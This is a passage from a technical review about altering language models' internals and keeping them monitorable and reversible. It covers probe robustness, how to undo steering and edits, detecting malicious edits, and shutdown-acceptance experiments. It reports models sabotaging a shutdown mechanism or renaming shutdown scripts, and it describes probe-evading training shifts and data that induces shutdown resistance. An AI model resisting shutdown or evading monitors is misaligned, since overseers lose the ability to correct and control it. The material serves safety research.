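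Training can produce the same failure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy a fixed probe. Its activations for harmful and harmless text stayed separable, but all of them shifted toward the side the probe classified as safe, until the harmful ones crossed the cutoff. An ordinary intervention does not push the model to satisfy the probe, so the shift may be smaller.

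The evidence on whether probes still work after weight changes at first seems contradictory. Duan fitted probes to two models, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. *Quantization*, which stores the weights with less precision, caused a big drop in probe performance in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA caused a big drop in 43% of tests, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to eight successors that developers had trained much more heavily, and AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

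Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the probes detect. The table shows Duan's results averaged over all 12 updates, and they varied widely by subject. The middle column gives the loss in the share of true cases detected at a cutoff that allows 1% false alarms.

| Subject of the probe | Median change in AUROC | Median change in cases detected | Tests with a big drop |
|---|---|---|---|
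| Private information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Safe and unsafe XSTest prompts | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

Tsatsos also used XSTest, which was by far the most stable subject in Duan's experiment. But even XSTest probes can fail. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that standard probes became clearly less reliable after small amounts of refusal training, though not after quantization alone. So a team can't assume that a probe will stay reliable just because a similar one did.

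The table also shows that AUROC isn't enough, so a team should check the probe at the cutoff it actually uses. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC loss was only 0.014, but at a cutoff strict enough for practical use, the share of target cases the probe caught typically fell by 11.7 percentage points.

A team also cannot tell whether a probe still works by measuring how far the model's activations have moved. In Tsatsos's experiment, the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy. A 35° rotation on its own would leave cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation along the old direction, which is often enough for a classifier.

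The most direct check is to test the original probe on the altered model at every dose, using labeled prompts that nobody used to build the probe. If the probe does badly, the team can train a new one on the altered activations. If the new probe works, the information is still there but has moved. If it also fails, the model may have lost the information, or may represent it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. In Duan's experiments, new probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a further test, a repair that realigned the new activations with the old ones, without using labels, fixed all 111 damaged probes. Those experiments covered weight changes, not steering.

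Less is known about NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they did not study this carefully. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on the original Qwen3-8B and used it on 20 copies that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret word. The NLA could recover secret words from these copies, though for six of them it worked better on an early layer than on the layer it was trained to read.

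Concept injection can test an NLA the way labeled prompts test a probe. The team injects known concepts with the intervention off and then on, and compares how often the NLA's descriptions name them. In the same trials, it can also ask the model to name the concepts. If the NLA names as many concepts with the intervention on but the model names fewer, the intervention has probably damaged the model's ability to report them. If both name fewer, the team can't tell from these trials whether the concepts have become harder to read or the NLA no longer suits the altered model.

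## Can an intervention be undone, and will the model accept it?

Whether a team can restore a model to its earlier state is a technical question, separate from the behavioral question of whether the model will accept being shut down or changed. People who control the files and the computer can restore the model even if it objects. Its acceptance matters more when it works as an agent with tools it could use to interfere, or when people ask its advice on whether to go ahead.

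### What a team needs to keep

| Change | How to undo it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or ablation through a hook | Remove the hook | The conversation up to the point where the hook started |
| Adapter in a separate file | Unload the adapter | The original weights, which the adapter leaves unchanged |
| Adapter merged into the weights, or an added term uvᵀ | Reload the original matrices, or subtract the addition | The original matrices for an exact result, or the addition for a close one |
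| Projection of a direction r out of a matrix W | Reload W, or add r(rᵀW) back | W, or r and the row rᵀW |
| Full fine-tuning | Reload the original model | All the original weights |

Saving only the edit, uvᵀ, takes much less space than saving the original matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 contains about 59 million numbers, while u and v together contain 18,432. But subtracting uvᵀ doesn't always restore the original exactly, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. A weight of 0.995 plus an edit of 0.012 is 1.007, which the computer stores as 1.01. Subtracting 0.012 later gives 0.998 instead of 0.995. Such errors are usually tiny, but the only way to rule them out is to save a copy of the original matrix.

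Subtraction also works poorly for removing one edit from a series. Suppose a team edits fact A and then fact B. The second edit is calculated with the first, u₁v₁ᵀ, already in place, so that the matrix produces the right output for B's key k. Removing the first edit changes that output by −u₁(v₁·k), so the model may now get B wrong. To keep only B, the team should reload the original matrix and edit B again.

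A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. The team can use it to confirm that the restored file is identical to the original. It can't reconstruct a lost file, so the team needs to store both the checksum and a copy of the original file.

### Why switching off the steering is not enough

At every layer, a transformer stores two vectors for each earlier position, a *key* and a *value*. Attention uses them to bring information forward, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. If a steering vector was on when the model processed a position, the stored vectors include its effect, and removing the steering hook does not recalculate them.

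Suppose an attention head gives weight aᵢ to position i, and the steering added αv to the activations hᵢ at some of these positions. Ignoring rescaling and the change in the weights aᵢ themselves, the head's values add up to

Σ aᵢW_V hᵢ + αA(W_V v),

where W_V is the matrix that produces the values and A is the share of attention on steered positions. If A is 0.4 after someone removes the hook, the head still brings in 40% of the vector's contribution that it would bring in if every position had been steered. This is not just a theoretical concern: Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the first turn's text fixed, so the effects they measured after removing the vector must have come from this stored information.

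The text the model has already written is a second route. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B toward irrelevant subjects. They then gave the first 500 to 2,000 characters of its answers to an unsteered copy, as if the copy had written them. The copy explicitly started over in only 7% to 13.5% of cases. It may also have returned to the original subject without saying so, but the experiment did not count those cases.

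A team that wants to continue a conversation without any effect from the steering can do the following:

1. Remove the hook.
2. Cut the conversation back to the last token before steering began. Also remove any notes or files that the steered model wrote and would read again.
3. Delete the stored keys and values, and have the unaltered model process the remaining text.
4. Give the same text to a fresh copy of the original model and check that the next-token probabilities match, apart from rounding.

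The same procedure applies when a team unloads an adapter or restores weights partway through a conversation. Software that serves many users often shares stored keys and values between prompts that begin the same way, so the team should also make sure that keys and values computed during steering aren't reused in someone else's conversation.

### Reversing an edit that nobody recorded

Someone who downloads an edited model may have neither the original weights nor a list of changes, and ordinary tests may not reveal a harmful edit. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that malicious edits could make models give wrong or unsafe answers while largely preserving their general abilities. Edits made with ROME also changed unrelated answers, and three models scored only 41% to 50% on keeping those answers the same, but a person would need to know the earlier answers to notice.

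Researchers first tried to detect edits one fact at a time. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers on a model's internal states and output probabilities that reliably distinguished edited facts from unedited ones, but this method requires a list of facts to check. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef and colleagues studied what they could learn from the edited weights alone.

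They first tried to recover the answer that an edit had inserted. They fed the model a fixed, meaningless input and trained the unedited weights of the affected layer until the model produced the inserted answer for each of 600 practice edits. On new edits, the method recovered 91% to 99% of the answers inserted by ROME, depending on the model, but only 2% to 3% of those inserted by AlphaEdit, which uses a null-space constraint. Someone without the original model would also have to make the practice edits on the altered copy, which could work less well.

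To reverse an edit, they used a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms from largest to smallest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

An edit that strongly promotes one answer may show up among the largest terms, so they deleted the first few. In GPT2-XL, the largest term pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the cosine was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several terms.

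Deleting a term also removes whatever the original matrix stored there. Suppose the original has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 10 to the first entry. The largest term of the edited matrix is then the 11, and deleting it leaves 0 and 2 on the diagonal, which removes the original 1 along with the edit.

The table shows the best results for single edits. An answer counts as restored if its first token matches the original model's.

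| Editing method | Model | Original answer restored | Inserted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 1.8% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 6.1% |

After the edits to Llama 3 8B were reversed, about one answer in seven was neither the original nor the inserted one. Removing false information is therefore easier than restoring the original answer. On six general language tasks, the reversed model did about as well as the edited one.

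Youssef and colleagues chose how many terms to delete by checking against the original model's answers, which an overseer without that model can't do. This matters little for ROME, because the results level off after about ten terms. For AlphaEdit, deleting 475 terms worked best in GPT2-XL and restored 81% of the answers, while deleting 2,162 worked best in Llama 3 8B and restored 64%. After 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits, the method restored between 47% and 67% of the answers, depending on the model.

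Deleting terms can also help reveal whether someone has edited a matrix. The researchers deleted between 0 and 15 terms and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary text. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. Llama 3 8B's averages were closer, at 1.36 and 1.84, so a check on a single model would be less certain.

This kind of reversal removes useful edits along with harmful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only chosen edits. Their method multiplies each entry of the leading singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ by a learned number between 0 and 1. It trains these numbers so that the model responds to the chosen facts as it would after a full reversal, with a penalty for changing the output at tokens other than the end of the subject's name.

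In one experiment, researchers made 100 edits and tried to reverse 50 of them. With ROME edits in Llama 3 8B, on one dataset, the model gave the original model's answers for 76% of the reversed facts and still gave the edited model's answers for 84% of the other 50. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 50% and 57%. A simpler approach, which used AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back, preserved the remaining edits better on this dataset but usually worse on a second one. Both approaches require knowing which facts to reverse.

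These studies tested factual answers and general language tasks, so they don't show that a reversed model refuses or reports as the original did. Restoring a saved copy of the original weights avoids this problem.

### Recovering while the steering is still on

Some models partly overcome steering by themselves. McKenzie and colleagues call this *endogenous steering resistance*. They asked five open models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, divided each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt out of 100 for relevance. They set the steering strength for each feature so that a first attempt would score about 30.

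In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered the probability question while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved by doing so in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved this way in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The experiment included only one large model, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training. It also did not detect recoveries that were not explicit in the answer.

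| Condition for Llama-3.3-70B | Started over | Started over and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Prompt telling it to get back on track if it goes off-topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| 26 features ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |

McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 features by comparing activations for correctly matched questions and answers with activations for shuffled pairs. Ablating random features that were active about as often and as strongly did not reduce recovery, which was 4.2% in that test. On 20 new prompts, ablating the 26 features cut recovery by 30% to 45%, so they contribute to recovery, but most of it remained without them.

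Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model start over, even if it doesn't detect the steering itself, and the steering vector interferes with the correction. When the unsteered copy read that text, it restarted more often than the steered model, which restarted in 2% to 3% of the matched cases. About 95% of the copy's restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. In 447 recoveries, the text after the correction averaged a relevance score of 54.5 while the steering continued, compared with 8.7 for steered answers with no correction. When the researchers began an answer with an on-topic passage of the same length as the corrected text and then turned on the steering, the continuation scored 30.4, so recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. Selection may explain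 some of the rest, because the 447 cases were by definition ones in which the answer had improved.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it start over more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that this tendency could help or harm safety. A model might recover from an attacker's vector, but also from one that overseers added to make it more honest, since it can't tell them apart. This is untested, because they steered only toward irrelevant subjects and left safety-relevant steering for future work. "Resistance" here refers only to text that returns to the question, whatever the reason. A team that relies on corrective steering should still read whole answers, because the effect may fade partway through.

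### Do models accept being shut down?

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why. A model had to request math problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut down the machine. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem.

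| What the instructions included | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that shutdown might come and that it must allow it | 84% |
| A statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs under the clearer instructions. All three models always complied when the shutdown notice came after they had submitted their answers. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the earlier resistance better than a drive to survive did.

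The strict definition makes the 7% look worse than it is, since in many of the other runs the model only submitted answers early or saved work. But in some runs under the 84% condition, the model tried to rename the shutdown script or remove permission to run it. The exact wording of the prompt matters, since Palisade's clearer prompts reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

A commenter on the post objected that a model could realize that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, the concern is that more training would strengthen this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that following instructions and trying to finish this particular task are enough to explain the results. Both explanations fit the data, but they predict different behavior when no instruction covers the situation. The models may also not have believed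 the threat. In 89% of the runs that failed despite the warning, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge.

Newer tests cover related kinds of acceptance. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models whether a company should replace them with a better system. It words some questions as whether to switch and others as whether to keep the current model, which helps separate a preference from a habit of saying yes. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) introduces a scale for how far a model complies with correction from ordinary users and applies it to twelve current models.

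### Acceptance before and after an internal change

A few experiments have measured whether a model accepts modification, before and after changing its internals. Most rely on the model's statements or its choice between answers. A typical question, quoted in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is whether the model consents to programmers replacing its objective with a slightly different one. *Curveball Steering* (2026) counts a model as accepting modification if it chooses an answer that promises full cooperation over one that states a preference for keeping its current capabilities.

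Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried to increase acceptance of shutdown directly. The model chose between STOP, which accepts a described shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. Davaripour calculated the direction in the activations that would most increase KEEP's score relative to STOP's, averaged it over 24 scenarios, and steered the activations the opposite way. A classifier first checked whether a prompt was about shutdown. If it was, and the model scored KEEP above STOP, the software tried five steering strengths and used the smallest that changed the answer to STOP.

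The test used 96 new scenarios, each with the answers in both orders, and nothing was actually shut down. The model chose STOP in 76 of 192 answers before steering and 78 after. Both changes occurred in scenarios where the model already chose STOP when the answers were in the other order. None of the 192 answers to questions on other subjects changed. The procedure accepted only changes from KEEP to STOP, so it could not have made acceptance worse. Davaripour did not compare it with random directions given the same five attempts.

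Larger models respond more strongly to steering toward acceptance, but the steering also weakens refusal. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward corrigibility, including accepting shutdown. The model chose corrigible answers more often, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%.

They then searched for a replacement vector v that would keep the benefit without the harm. Let z be the activation at a later layer, v_A the original vector, x an ordinary corrigibility prompt and y a harmful one. The search minimized

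‖z_v(x) − z_{v_A}(x)‖² + λ‖z_v(y) − z_0(y)‖².

The first term keeps the model close to its steered state on ordinary prompts, and the second keeps it close to its unsteered state, z_0, on harmful ones. λ sets their relative weight. The replacement vector brought compliance with harmful prompts to about the unsteered level or below while preserving the increase in corrigible answers. The search used only 32 prompts of each kind, but a team has to repeat it for every new vector.

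Weight changes can also make a model less accepting of intervention even when nothing in the training data mentions the subject. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking training examples that would give a model an unrelated behavior. They targeted eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown. They counted a dataset as successful only if the model showed the behavior clearly more often after training than before.

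The search produced 6,575 such datasets across the eight behaviors. Machine learning researchers who read a sample picked out an induced behavior only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ye and colleagues searched for harmful combinations, so their count doesn't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning makes a model resist shutdown. But the researchers' low accuracy means a team can't rule out this effect by reading its training data.

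The blackmail test comes closest to measuring actions. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced a shutdown, with and without its recognition that it was being tested suppressed. No published experiment appears to test whether an everyday intervention, such as steering for brevity or editing a fact, changes what a model with tools does when people try to shut it down or reverse that intervention.

The math-problem scenario could fill this gap. A team could run it on the original model, the altered model and a copy with a random change of similar impact, and compare how often each allows the shutdown. The version in which Gemini complied 84% of the time would be especially useful, because it leaves room for compliance to rise or fall. The team could also replace the shutdown notice with a request to restore the original weights, and record whether the altered model leaves the saved copy alone.
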